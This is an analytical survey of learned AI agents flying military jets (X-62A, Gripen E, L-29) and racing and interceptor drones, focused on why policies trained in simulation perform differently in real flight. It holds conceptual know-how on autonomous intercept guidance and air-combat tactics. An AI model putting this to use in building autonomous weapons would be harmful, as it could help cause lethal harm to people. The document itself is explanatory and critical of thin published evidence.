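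TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* notes that an MQ-20 drone with the same pod had already shown it could detect and track targets autonomously. Using a live sensor to guide an intercept was new for the X-62A. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, test wing spokesman Chase Kohler said that human operators had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, while the AI did so itself in Have Heat. Kohler's statement is hard to reconcile with Hefron's account of the data link.

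### What changes when a sensor supplies the observations

The most basic change is the loss of range data. *Reinforcement Learning for Angle-Only Intercept Guidance of Maneuvering Targets* (2019) explains that radar measures a target's distance and closing speed, while a passive infrared sensor measures only its direction. A jet 10 kilometres away crossing the view at 200 metres per second and one 20 kilometres away crossing at 400 metres per second both appear to move at about 1.1 degrees per second, though a data link would distinguish them immediately.

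An aircraft can work out the range by moving. If it shifts 1 kilometre sideways, the direction to a stationary object changes by 5.7 degrees if the object is 10 kilometres away and by 2.9 degrees if it is 20 kilometres away. A manoeuvring target makes the calculation harder, because the change in direction may come from either aircraft's movement. The policy, or the tracking software that feeds it, therefore has to combine observations over time, and the best route to the target may not give the best measurements.

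The agent can also lose its target, because a sensor covers only part of the sky and clouds can block its view. A sharp turn that would be excellent with perfect information may put the target out of sight. With a data link, the agent can track a cooperating target whichever way the aircraft points.

Real sensor errors also tend to persist from one measurement to the next. Simulators often add a new random error at every step, which a policy can average out. A hundred independent errors of about 1 degree average to about 0.1 degrees. But if the sensor is misaligned by 1 degree, the average of a hundred measurements is still wrong by 1 degree, or about 350 metres at a range of 20 kilometres. Domain randomisation can prepare a policy for this if the simulator picks a random alignment error at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout.

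Drone research shows that these difficulties can lower a policy's success rate. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), a policy used camera data to fly a drone through a moving gap. It succeeded less often as the tests became more realistic, partly because of errors in perception. On the real drone it succeeded in 8 of 10 flights, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent.

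It is unclear how much of this the Have Heat agents had to deal with. Lockheed Martin writes that the pod tracked the T-38 and fed the result to the agent, which suggests that conventional software found the target in the infrared picture and the agent received a processed track. The published accounts do not say whether that track included a range estimate.

They also give the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts, the starting distances, what counted as an intercept or whether the T-38 tried to escape. Even if all 27 were consecutive successes under similar conditions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. The target and the sensor were real, but the T-38 was part of the test and not an enemy trying to hide or fight back.

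The next sensor will be the PhantomStrike radar. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers should finish installing it by the end of 2026, and that more elaborate tests should start in early 2027. A radar can measure range and closing speed, but unlike an infrared sensor, it emits signals that an enemy may detect or jam.

The Air Force also wants agents to operate the radar. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) quotes a 2024 request to industry for a system that would let machine learning process the raw radar data and control the sensor, including in modes that people could not use. The policy would then decide where to point the radar as well as where to fly, and its simulator would have to reproduce what the radar would detect after each choice.

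## Long-range air combat on the Gripen E: learned tactics above a conventional autopilot

In spring 2025 a learned agent flew a Gripen E, a production fighter built by the Swedish company Saab, in practice combat beyond visual range. The agent was Centaur, from the German defence company Helsing. On the third flight it flew against a real Gripen D with a human pilot. In November 2026 Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents. Other agents had flown long-range engagements on the X-62A in December 2022, but only against simulated adversaries.

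These agents choose the tactics, while conventional software keeps the aircraft stable. This protects a policy from many errors in the simulated aerodynamics but not from errors in the simulated enemy. Nearly all the public information about the flights comes from the companies that built the agents or the aircraft.

| | L-29 jet trainer, 2024 | Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Gripen E with Saab's agents, 2026 |
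|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Lockheed Martin | Helsing | Saab |
| Number of flights | Not published | Three | Not published |
| Opponent | Virtual | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Not published |
| Source of the opponent's position | Simulation | Real sensors, sometimes with outside data | Not published |
| Weapons | Simulated | Simulated | Not published |
| Pilot's role | Not described | Hands over control, receives cues to fire, can take over | Not described |
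| Published result | No figures | "50/50" | No figures |

### Delayed results and hidden intentions

In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an agent always had its opponent's position and did damage as soon as it pointed its nose at the other aircraft. In long-range combat, a pilot fires at a track, which is the aircraft's running estimate of a target's position and motion, and then has to wait for the result.

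In one test shot in *BVR Sim*, a missile fired from 30 kilometres away took 36 seconds to hit an F-16 flying straight. The simulator's policies make a decision every 0.4 seconds, so a policy would make 90 more decisions before the missile hit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 90 steps away counts for 40 per cent of its value. If the policy moved the control surfaces fifty times a second, as the AlphaDogfight agents could, the same hit would be 1,800 steps away and count for about a seventy-millionth of its value. Designers can reduce this effect by raising the discount factor or by having the policy make fewer decisions per second.

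The policy must also learn which of those 90 decisions mattered. After launch, the aircraft may have to keep tracking the target and sending the target's position to the missile until the missile's own seeker can take over. If the aircraft turns away early, it is safer from return fire, but its missile is more likely to miss. The aircraft carries few missiles and cannot call them back, so a wasted shot may lead to defeat several minutes later.

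Deciding when to fire involves a similar trade-off. A missile's motor burns for only part of the flight, and drag then slows the missile down. If the aircraft fires from far away, the target has time to turn and outrun the missile, but waiting for a better shot gives the enemy time to fire first. The policy has to make this choice using a track that may be old or wrong.

Even a perfect track would not reveal what the enemy intends. An aircraft that turns away may be retreating, evading a missile or trying to draw its opponent into a trap. In *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E*, Felstead (2025) reports that Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, likened this kind of combat to "supersonic chess". The comparison suits the planning involved, but pilots, unlike chess players, do not have a complete view of their opponent's position.

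### How Helsing trained Centaur

Centaur learned by self-play in a Gripen simulator (Sprenger, 2025). The scenario was a duel between two missile-armed aircraft inside a fixed combat area. Each side had support from an airborne early warning aircraft, which carried a powerful radar and stayed outside the area.

*AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025) describes a weekly cycle in which Helsing trained a new version of the agent for three or four days, then Saab tested it in a Gripen simulator and sent back its findings for the next version. Each version gained about 30 years of simulated flying. The project began on 1 January 2025, and Centaur first flew on 28 May.

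Other figures for Centaur's experience are hard to reconcile. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, told reporters in June that the agent had flown the equivalent of about 50 pilot-years in a few hours of simulation. But AIAA's *Saab to Install AI on Gripen E Aircraft* (2025), relaying an Aviation Week report from March, gives 1.2 million flight hours, or 137 years of continuous flying. The companies may have been counting different things.

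Bordes's figure is at least technically plausible. On one desktop processor, *BVR Sim* runs a duel about 104 times faster than real time. A thousand copies running at that speed would produce 50 years of continuous flying in just over four hours. Neither figure measures how varied Centaur's opponents were. That variety matters because self-play can leave a policy unprepared for an enemy that fights differently from its copies.

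The Gripen's design shortened the work that followed training. Donald (2025), in *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials*, explains that the aircraft separates mission software from flight-critical software. Engineers can therefore change the mission software without repeating expensive clearance tests of the flight-critical software. Saab ran Centaur on the jet's ordinary computers and flew it in civil airspace, whereas the American dogfights had depended on the specially built X-62A.

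### Three flights over the Baltic

Saab (2025) reports three flights with Centaur on a Gripen E, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. Helsing (2025) gives the same dates. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* contradicts both companies' accounts by describing the first two as simulator sessions.

The third flight tested how well Centaur fought. The team varied the starting distance, speed and relative direction of the two aircraft, and the Gripen E used its own sensors to track the Gripen D. The flight took place almost a year before Have Heat used a live sensor to guide an agent on the X-62A.

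Both fighters also received information from an early warning aircraft, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). In some engagements the team switched off Centaur's command-and-control data to see how it performed with less outside information. This directly tested the observation part of the sim-to-real gap, but neither company has published how much Centaur's performance changed.

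It is also unclear how much of the sensing problem the policy had to solve. Helsing writes that Centaur processed "native inputs" from the onboard sensors. Nilsson's slides list among its inputs a "fused situational picture", which other software has already combined from several sources. A policy given this picture doesn't have to find a target in raw radar returns, though it still has to deal with any errors in the track.

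The pilot switched Centaur on and handed over control. The agent then manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. Sprenger reports that the agent also avoided flight paths that could have put the aircraft at a disadvantage in a closer dogfight. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. Johan Segertoft, head of Saab's Gripen business, told TWZ that the pilot remains the aircraft's commander and that the agent frees the pilot's attention for other things.

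One of the pilots was Marcus Wandt, an astronaut and Saab's chief innovation officer. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* reports Wandt's impression that Centaur behaved predictably and used the aircraft's full performance without exceeding its limits or causing a disconnection. Wandt also saw it feint, appearing to attack with a missile and then re-engaging. He is an experienced test pilot, but also a senior employee of the company that makes the aircraft.

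### The 50/50 result

One of Nilsson's slides has the question "Who won?" with the answer "50/50…in May". The slide does not give the number of engagements or state whether they were real, simulated or both. If Centaur had won five of ten engagements, its true win rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 81 per cent.

The aircraft fired no real missiles, so the testers needed some way to decide whether each shot would have hit. The companies have not explained how they did this. If they used a missile model, part of Centaur's score in real flight would have come from a simulation. A model that overestimated the missile's range, for example, would reward an agent in flight for firing too early, just as it had in training.

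Helsing claims that Centaur already has "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft during complex missions. An even record against skilled pilots would be consistent with that claim, but there is too little published evidence to confirm it. Wandt was more cautious, telling TWZ that it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support, and that pilots who still had a chance would soon lose it.

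Neither company has published Centaur's win rate in the simulator against the same pilots, so outsiders cannot calculate its sim-to-real gap. Saab planned more flights for the rest of 2025. Nilsson said later trials might pit two Gripens with agents against two crewed aircraft in a simulator, whereas the US Air Force plans multi-aircraft tests on modified F-16s.

### Saab's own agents

Saab's announcement of November 2026 is less detailed than its account of the Centaur flights. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that an agent controlled a Gripen E by itself in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Saab calls the capability "validated under real flight conditions", but the published accounts do not give the number of flights, the opponent, the sensors and weapons used, the pilot's duties or the outcome of any engagement.

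Saab developed the agents in its "AI Fighter Pilot Academy", a set of training and testing tools. The agents accumulated millions of simulated flight hours, and the training system evaluated their actions against defined objectives. That description fits reinforcement learning, but Saab refers only to "various AI techniques", so some agents may have learned in other ways.

NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, a Russian summary of a FlightGlobal report, adds that Saab had worked on the agents for two years. Engineers tested them under difficult conditions, including interference, before installing them on the aircraft. The summary also says that an agent practised suppressing enemy air defences during the trials, which Halldale does not mention.

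Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months. That schedule is ambitious for agents with no published combat results. Nilsson has acknowledged that much work remains, and Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* quotes him as saying that the harder question is how to turn the successful flights into a reliable capability that can keep learning and improving.

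### Leaving the flying to an autopilot

A policy can move the control surfaces directly, as in van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor drone, or it can choose a heading, speed and altitude and leave a conventional controller to reach them. In *BVR Sim*, each decision can change the desired heading by up to 45 degrees, altitude by up to 80 metres and speed by up to 80 metres per second. The policy also decides whether to fire, but the simulator selects the target and the weapon.

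The controller corrects many differences between the simulated and the real aircraft because it keeps comparing what the aircraft is doing with what the policy asked for. Suppose it turns the aircraft at a rate proportional to the remaining heading error. After t seconds,

remaining error = initial error × e^(−r × t)

where r measures how strongly the aircraft responds. If r is 0.5 per second in the simulator, an aircraft told to turn 45 degrees is within 0.3 degrees of its new heading after 10 seconds. If the real aircraft responds 20 per cent less strongly, r is 0.4 and the remaining error is 0.8 degrees. The policy would hardly notice the difference. A fixed sequence of control movements that produced a 45-degree turn in the simulator would turn the real aircraft only 36 degrees.

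A policy that moves the control surfaces can also detect and correct its errors, but it learned to do so on the simulated aircraft. Engineers can tune a conventional controller on the real aircraft before the policy flies.

The controller cannot give an aircraft performance that it lacks. If a simulated fighter accelerates faster than the real one, a policy may learn to run from missiles that the real aircraft cannot outrun. Limiting an agent to headings, speeds and altitudes also rules out some tactics. Such an agent could not have commanded the negative-g turn that surprised the Have Remy crew, and it would struggle to keep a gun aimed within one degree of a target. These limits matter less in long-range combat, where the missile does the final aiming.

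Saab and Helsing have not published the exact commands that Centaur sends to the Gripen. Nilsson's slides list them only as navigation and manoeuvring. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier open simulator, developed by Saab engineers and a university partner, in which the policy issues high-level commands for heading, altitude and throttle. Centaur may use similar commands, but the public evidence shows only that the Gripen's flight control software remained separate.

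### Lockheed Martin's L-29 flights

The L-29 flights are a clearer example of this design. In *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024), Lockheed Martin describes working with the University of Iowa to have an agent fly a full-size L-29 jet trainer by giving heading, speed and altitude commands.

Each flight contained eight test cases in which the agent commanded a real aircraft against a virtual adversary. The missiles on both sides were also virtual. In some cases the two sides met head-on, and in others they approached at an angle. The agent also had to support its own missile after launch and defeat an incoming one.

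Lockheed reported "clean sim-to-real transfer" of the learned behaviour. Tom Schnell, the Iowa professor who led the university's work, said the complete system performed even better in flight than in simulation. This could happen if the simulator was harsher than reality or if a small number of flights happened to go well. Lockheed did not publish scores for either setting, so nobody outside the project can check.

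Even so, successful transfer is more plausible here than for the whole combat problem, because the flights tested the parts of the system most likely to transfer well. The controller handled the differences between the real and simulated jet, and the virtual adversary could behave exactly as it had in training.

### One policy in five aircraft

The simulated duels in *BVR Sim* measure the controller's contribution. The developers trained one policy only on the F-16 and another on five types of aircraft. They tested both policies in every type, with a controller matched to each aircraft and with the F-16's controller in all of them. The table gives the percentage of duels won.

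| Aircraft flown | F-16 policy, matched controller | F-16 policy, F-16 controller | Five-aircraft policy, matched controller | Five-aircraft policy, F-16 controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.81 | 53.13 | 65.85 | 65.63 |
| F-15 | 47.40 | 24.90 | 52.92 | 35.71 |
| F/A-18 | 22.00 | 1.88 | 33.54 | 0.78 |
| F-22 | 80.11 | 0.00 | 77.08 | 0.34 |
| F-4N | 32.47 | 26.04 | 47.08 | 44.68 |
| Average without the F-16 | 45.50 | 13.21 | 52.66 | 20.38 |

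On the F-16, the two conditions are identical, and the scores differ by about 0.3 points, which is consistent with chance. On the four aircraft it had never flown, the F-16 policy averaged 45.50 per cent with matched controllers and 13.21 per cent without them. The loss was greatest on the F/A-18 and F-22, whose responses differ most from those the F-16's controller is designed for.

Training on all five aircraft did not solve this problem. The five-aircraft policy won 77.08 per cent of its duels in an F-22 with the right controller, but almost none with the wrong one, when the aircraft failed to follow the policy's commands.

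The win rates also depend on how good each aircraft is. The policy trained on the F-16 did better in the F-22 than in the F-16, and a rule-based pilot also did best in the F-22. The average of 45.50 per cent therefore does not measure how much skill the policy retained.

With matched controllers, the policy trained on all five aircraft scored 13 points higher than the F-16 policy on the F-16 and about 7 points higher on average on the other four aircraft. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that unfamiliar aircraft hurt the F-16 policy's performance once the controllers matched. This reading is tentative because the developers could recover only overall totals from an older experiment and did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

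The results support the choice of action level for transferring tactics between aircraft, but they do not measure transfer from simulation to reality.

### The tactical gap

An autopilot carries out bad tactical decisions as accurately as good ones. If the simulator misrepresents the enemy's missile, for example, the policy may command the aircraft to turn away too late.

The test shot in *BVR Sim* gives an idea of the size of such an error. When its developers changed only the missile's guidance method, the flight time fell from 36 to 28 seconds and the arrival speed rose from Mach 1.35 to 1.71. A policy trained to expect the slower missile would have 20 fewer decisions in which to escape. This was a single example from an archived study and did not use data from a real missile, but Scukins and colleagues also warn that small changes in equipment performance may drastically change the outcome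 of air combat, so a strategy that works in one scenario may fail in another.

Mistakes about the enemy's behaviour are even harder to find. Suppose that in training, opponents turn away 80 per cent of the time after firing a missile and 20 per cent of the time when they have not fired. If half of them have fired, a turn means an 80 per cent chance that a missile is on its way. If a real enemy turns away equally often in both cases, the chance after a turn is still only 50 per cent. A policy that cannot detect the missile will still treat the turn as a strong warning, so the enemy can drive it off without firing.

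The crewed Gripen D was a better test of this than a virtual adversary, because its pilot could try something Centaur's copies had never done. But Saab builds both aircraft and could presumably model the Gripen D unusually well. The pilot had also agreed to the test, which used a fixed area and simulated missiles. An enemy would choose when to fight, might jam the Gripen's radar and could carry missiles whose real performance Saab does not know.

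## Racing and interceptor drones: measuring the gap and correcting the simulator with flight data

Some researchers who work with small drones have published scores for the same policy in the simulator and in flight, which the X-62A and Gripen E teams have not done. Their drones weigh between 27 grams and about 3 kilograms, so crashes are cheap and a team can repeat a test many times. One racing drone flew 483 recorded laps in a week. Universities run most of these projects and publish enough detail for outsiders to check the results.

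Most of this research is civilian. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs that won races against human champions in 2022. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a later racing drone from Delft University of Technology. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025), from the University of Hertfordshire, compares five controllers on a 27-gram quadcopter.

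Two other studies have a military or security purpose. Van Hamersveld and colleagues built their fixed-wing interceptor to stop military drones. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a drone to catch intruding drones in a net. Gavin works for the defence company Thales.

| Study | Real in the flight tests | Simulated in the flight tests | Flying reported |
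|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Drone, track, human opponents | Nothing | 483 laps, including 25 races |
| Bahnam and colleagues | Drone, track, human opponents | Nothing | 43 flights with the most reliable policy |
| van Hamersveld and colleagues | Interceptor, and the target in 6 attempts | Target in 14 attempts | 20 attempts |
| Gavin and colleagues | Pursuing drone | Evading drone | 28 seconds |
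| Agyei and colleagues | Drone | Nothing | A sequence of height changes with each controller |

The methods for finding and correcting errors in a simulator's physics carry over to military aircraft, but the racing results carry over less well because gates stand still and the drone has a map of the course. Drone racing and military drone production share people and hardware. According to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026), the Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, a company founded by drone racers. Its Archer AI model can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, but the company's description leaves out how it developed that software. Neros also supplies the drones for an autonomous drone race organised by the defence company Anduril, which offers the winners jobs as well as prize money (Blasting News' *Anduril lancia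 l'AI Grand Prix* (2026)).

### Fitting the simulator to the aircraft

Engineers usually begin with system identification. They choose equations for the aircraft's behaviour and use recorded flights to find the numbers in them. For example, van Hamersveld and colleagues modelled the lift on their interceptor as

lift coefficient = a + b × angle of attack + c × elevator position

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The team recorded flights and used least squares to find the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared differences between measured and calculated lift.

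The lift estimate depends heavily on the measurements. The team used the autopilot's estimate of the angle of attack on the first of three flights and measured the angle with a small wind vane on the other two. At an angle of 5 degrees with the elevator centred, the lift coefficient is 0.33 based on data from the first flight, and 0.65 and 0.55 based on data from the other two. A simulator based on the first flight alone would have had roughly 40 to 50 per cent too little lift.

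Even with data from the better flights, the models had large errors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the lift model scored about 0.8 and the model of sideways force no more than 0.12. The team considered this good enough to start training and relied on domain randomisation to compensate for the remaining errors.

The simulator also contained a programming error that the team discovered only after the flight tests. The code confused accelerations relative to the ground with accelerations relative to the aircraft, which made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy still flew the real aircraft, so a successful flight is weak evidence that the simulator was accurate. An error that made turning too easy might have hurt the policy's performance more.

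### Residual models

System identification can only find the best numbers for the chosen equations. If the equations leave out an effect, such as the air one propeller pushes into another, no choice of numbers will fully reproduce it. A residual model adds a learned correction:

x_next = f(x, u) + r(x, u)

Here x is the current state, u is the command, f is the simulator's prediction of the next state and r is the correction. Each recorded moment of flight gives one example of r, the actual next state minus the predicted one. Aljalbout and colleagues also describe a variant that corrects the commands going into the simulator instead of the states coming out.

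Small corrections to the simulator matter because errors accumulate. If the simulator predicts an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared and the real drone achieves 18, then after half a second the drone is 1 metre per second slower and 25 centimetres further back than predicted. A few such errors can make a racing drone miss a gate 1.5 metres wide.

### How Swift used 50 seconds of flight data

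Swift's perception system combines camera images with measurements of acceleration and rotation to estimate where the drone is on the track. The policy, a network with two layers of 128 units, uses that estimate and the position of the next gate to choose the total thrust and the rates of rotation. A conventional controller then sets the motor speeds.

Kaufmann and colleagues prepared the policy in five steps:

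1. They trained it in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The reward favoured progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and smooth commands, with a penalty for crashing.
2. They flew it on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. Cameras around the track, known as a motion-capture system, gave the policy its exact position. Meanwhile the drone recorded what its own sensors would have reported.
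3. They compared these recordings with the simulator and fitted one residual model for the dynamics and another for perception.
4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.
5. They flew the retrained policy using only the drone's own sensors.

The dynamics model corrects the drone's acceleration in the simulator. For any simulated state and thrust, it finds the five most similar moments in the flight recordings and uses their errors to estimate the correction. The recordings contained only 800 to 1,000 moments in total. This simple method worked because the same manoeuvre produced nearly the same dynamics error each time.

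Perception errors varied more from flight to flight, so the team modelled them with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process gives a range of plausible errors for each state instead of a single value. The simulator draws errors from that range so that they change gradually, as they do when a real position estimate drifts.

The team then repeated the process with data from the retrained policy, but this made almost no difference. In simulation, lap times changed by about 0.02 seconds and the distance from the centre of the gates by about 9 centimetres. One round was enough for this drone on this track, but that does not show how much data a fighter would need, since it operates over a much wider range of speeds, heights and loads.

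Step 2 is also harder to repeat outside a laboratory. Engineers can calculate a perception error only if they know where their aircraft really was. To calculate the error in tracking an enemy missile or aircraft, they would also need the target's true position, which the opponent will not give them.

### What the corrections achieved

Kaufmann and colleagues tested in simulation how much the corrections helped. They compared Swift with a policy trained without real data, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. With simple physics and perfect information, all four completed the track. When the team added realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, only Swift could complete a lap.

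This comparison favours Swift because the sensor errors in the test came from the same residual model it had trained with. The team acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because only Swift had real data. When they gave the other methods the same model of sensor errors, those methods completed more of the track, but only Swift finished reliably.

In the real races, Swift faced three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates and 75-metre laps. The pilots had a week to practise. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its 15 wins in 25 races are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 41 to 77 per cent. Its advantage in speed is clearer than its advantage in wins, as its best race time was half a second faster than any human's.

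Some of Swift's advantage did not come from its training. It responded to new information in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and its sensors measured accelerations that a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But its camera delivered only 30 frames per second, compared with 120 for the pilots' cameras.

Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. It received no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. The human pilots could slow down to protect a lead and carry on after a crash if their drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash.

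Its perception system also depended on the track looking as it did in the training data, so a change in lighting could make it fail. The team suggests collecting data under more varied conditions, but that would reduce the advantage of needing only 50 seconds of flight. A military drone would have to cope with weather, smoke and unfamiliar places.

### The races of 2025 and 2026

In its April 2025 race, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League removed much of the help that Swift had. Teams could not use motion capture at any stage, measure the track precisely or modify it. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a 170-metre course on which each drone had one forward-facing camera and a sensor that measured acceleration and rotation.

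The Delft team's MonoRace system won. It completed two laps in 16.56 seconds, at least 2.5 seconds faster than any human time in the knockout races. MonoRace eliminated three human world champions, but the published results give no finishing time for any of them in those heats, and none for MonoRace in the final. The pilots evidently lost because they did not complete the course, so the heats are better evidence of who could finish at high speed than of how large the difference in pace was.

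MonoRace reached this level with domain randomisation and no residual model. Its small network sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies, varying the drone's physical parameters by 40 per cent or more for most of them. Domain randomisation failed in Swift's simulated comparison, but the two systems had different sensors, controllers and tracks, so the results do not show which method is better in general.

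The team also compared flight with simulation by running each policy 100 times in a simulator whose parameters varied by 30 per cent. Average simulated times were close to the real ones. Simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not reproduce the errors in camera-based position estimates that sometimes caused real crashes. The simulator was therefore better at predicting how fast a policy would fly than whether it would finish, and the second prediction usually matters more for a military aircraft.

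The team had no motion capture, so it used pictures from the drone's camera to correct its model of the drone. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle changed after crashes and repairs. The team flew the course with one of its safer policies, calculated where the gates should have appeared in each picture, and adjusted the assumed camera angle until the calculated gates overlapped the gates in the pictures as closely as possible. A military unit could recalibrate a repaired drone in the same way if it had landmarks of known size and position.

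Human champions can still beat autonomous drones. In January 2026, MinChan Kim, the human champion, narrowly beat one in a best-of-nine final in Abu Dhabi, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers. The fastest autonomous lap, by the Technology Innovation Institute's team, took 12.032 seconds, and Delft's best took 12.832. In October, DeGeurin's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (2026) reported that an autonomous drone had won a major race against three former human world champions. This may refer to MonoRace's victory in 2025, which fits the same description.

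### The interceptor in flight

Van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor had to follow a moving target instead of a mapped course. During its first flights, the operators struggled to keep the target in the camera's view while they switched the policy on. When an attempt failed, the team could not tell whether the policy had flown badly or the software had not found the target.

The team replaced the real target with a virtual one to separate the two problems. A program used the interceptor's position and attitude to calculate where a target 1.7 metres wide would appear in the picture, then sent that information through the same tracking software. The real interceptor had to fly the interception, but missed detections could no longer make the target disappear. The team tried a stationary virtual target first, then a moving one, and finally a real aircraft whose pilot tried to evade.

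| Target | Attempts | Successes counted by the team | Distance at closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | Within a few metres |
| Virtual, moving at 8 m/s | 8 | 4 | Under 3 m in the successes, 5.6 and 7.3 m in two misses |
| Real, manoeuvring | 6 | 3 | About 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 m in the successes |

In two of the five successes against the stationary target, the pilot switched the policy off just before the pass. The aircraft continued through the target without pilot input, so the policy had already aimed it correctly. In the one failure, the aircraft turned away about 70 metres from the target.

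Two attempts against the moving virtual target ended early because the interceptor steered away. The team thinks the tracking software had produced a range estimate far outside the values used in training, a distribution shift that arose within the aircraft's own software even though the detections were artificial.

The results against the real target should be interpreted with the most caution. The team defined an interception as coming within 3 metres, and none of the three estimated distances was that small. The team estimated the distances from video frames because the target's flight log was corrupted, and the aircraft probably came closer than two of the estimates suggest. Both pilots also took over at the end to prevent a collision. The flights show that the policy could bring the aircraft close to an evading target, but not that it could reliably finish the attack.

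In one failure, the interceptor chased what was probably a bird or another aircraft, which the operators had mistaken for the target. The simulator included missed detections and inaccurate bounding boxes but no false targets.

The sim-to-real gap is hard to calculate from these results. In simulations of medium difficulty, the policy intercepted 83 per cent of targets when it approached from behind, 58 per cent head-on and 47 per cent at an angle of 45 degrees. The real flights mixed approach directions, and four successes in eight attempts are consistent with a true success rate of 22 to 78 per cent. The team also trained more than 120 policies and reported only the one that worked in flight, so the study does not measure how often the method produces a usable policy.

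The speeds were also far below those of the intended targets. The real target flew at about 15 metres per second, while Shahed-type drones can exceed 250 kilometres per hour, or about 70 metres per second. The interceptor's estimated top speed was 40 metres per second. In simulation, a simple rule that always steers towards the target intercepted 91.8 per cent of targets flying at 20 metres per second, while the policy intercepted 70.2 per cent. The policy had trained mostly on slower targets.

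### How timing can undo a policy

One cause of poor early flights was that data reached the policy too slowly. It had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second, but the software on the aircraft supplied only 10 to 20. Matching the two rates was a key step towards a successful transfer.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose the aircraft is pointing in the wrong direction, and the policy commands a turn that would remove half the error in one fiftieth of a second. The aircraft keeps turning at that rate until the next update. If T is the time between updates in seconds, then

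next error = (1 − 25 × T) × current error

| Updates per second | T | Error is multiplied by | An error of 1 degree after four updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 s | 0.5 | 0.06 degrees |
| 20 | 0.05 s | −0.25 | 0.004 degrees |
| 10 | 0.10 s | −1.5 | 5.1 degrees |

The same policy controls the same aircraft at three update rates. At 50 updates a second, the error shrinks smoothly. At 20, the aircraft overshoots slightly each time but still settles. At 10, each command lasts five times as long as intended, so the aircraft turns too far, then turns even farther back.

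Delay has a similar effect even when updates are frequent. If the aircraft corrects continuously but its information is d seconds old, the error dies away only when 25 × d is less than π/2, so the delay must be below about 63 milliseconds. Real aircraft also take time to respond, which leaves less room for delay than in this example. The interceptor's simulator included assumed lags of 50 milliseconds in the control surfaces and 400 milliseconds in the propeller.

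Slow data can also cause tracking errors. The interceptor's tracking filter predicts the target's movement in steps of 0.02 seconds. If such a filter ran only ten times a second but still assumed 0.02-second steps, it would predict only a fifth of the distance the target moved between updates.

A delay does less harm if the policy has trained with it. Swift's delay is 40 milliseconds, in which it travels 0.9 metres at 22 metres per second, about its top speed. A policy that always experiences this delay in training can learn to act early, but if the delay in flight is 80 milliseconds, it will act another 0.9 metres late. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore recommend measuring delays and update rates as part of system identification and using the same software components in the simulator and on the aircraft. Van Hamersveld's team varied the rate between 40 and 50 hertz in training, but this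 did not prepare the interceptor's policy for 10 hertz.

### A real pursuer and a simulated evader

Gavin and colleagues measured the simulator's errors one step at a time. They trained a pursuer and an evader against each other, without domain randomisation, in about an hour and a half. A real quadcopter running the pursuer's policy then chased a simulated evader in an indoor arena 8 metres square and 5 metres high. It caught the evader seven times in 28 seconds without crashing.

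The real drone averaged one catch every 4 seconds over 28 seconds of flight. In simulation, the average time to a catch was 3.8 seconds, with failed attempts counted as 10 seconds. The two figures are close, but they do not measure quite the same thing, and the flight sample is very small. Motion capture supplied the real drone's position and the simulation supplied the evader's, so the pursuer never had to find its target. The policy ran on a ground computer, which sent commands to the drone by radio 100 times a second.

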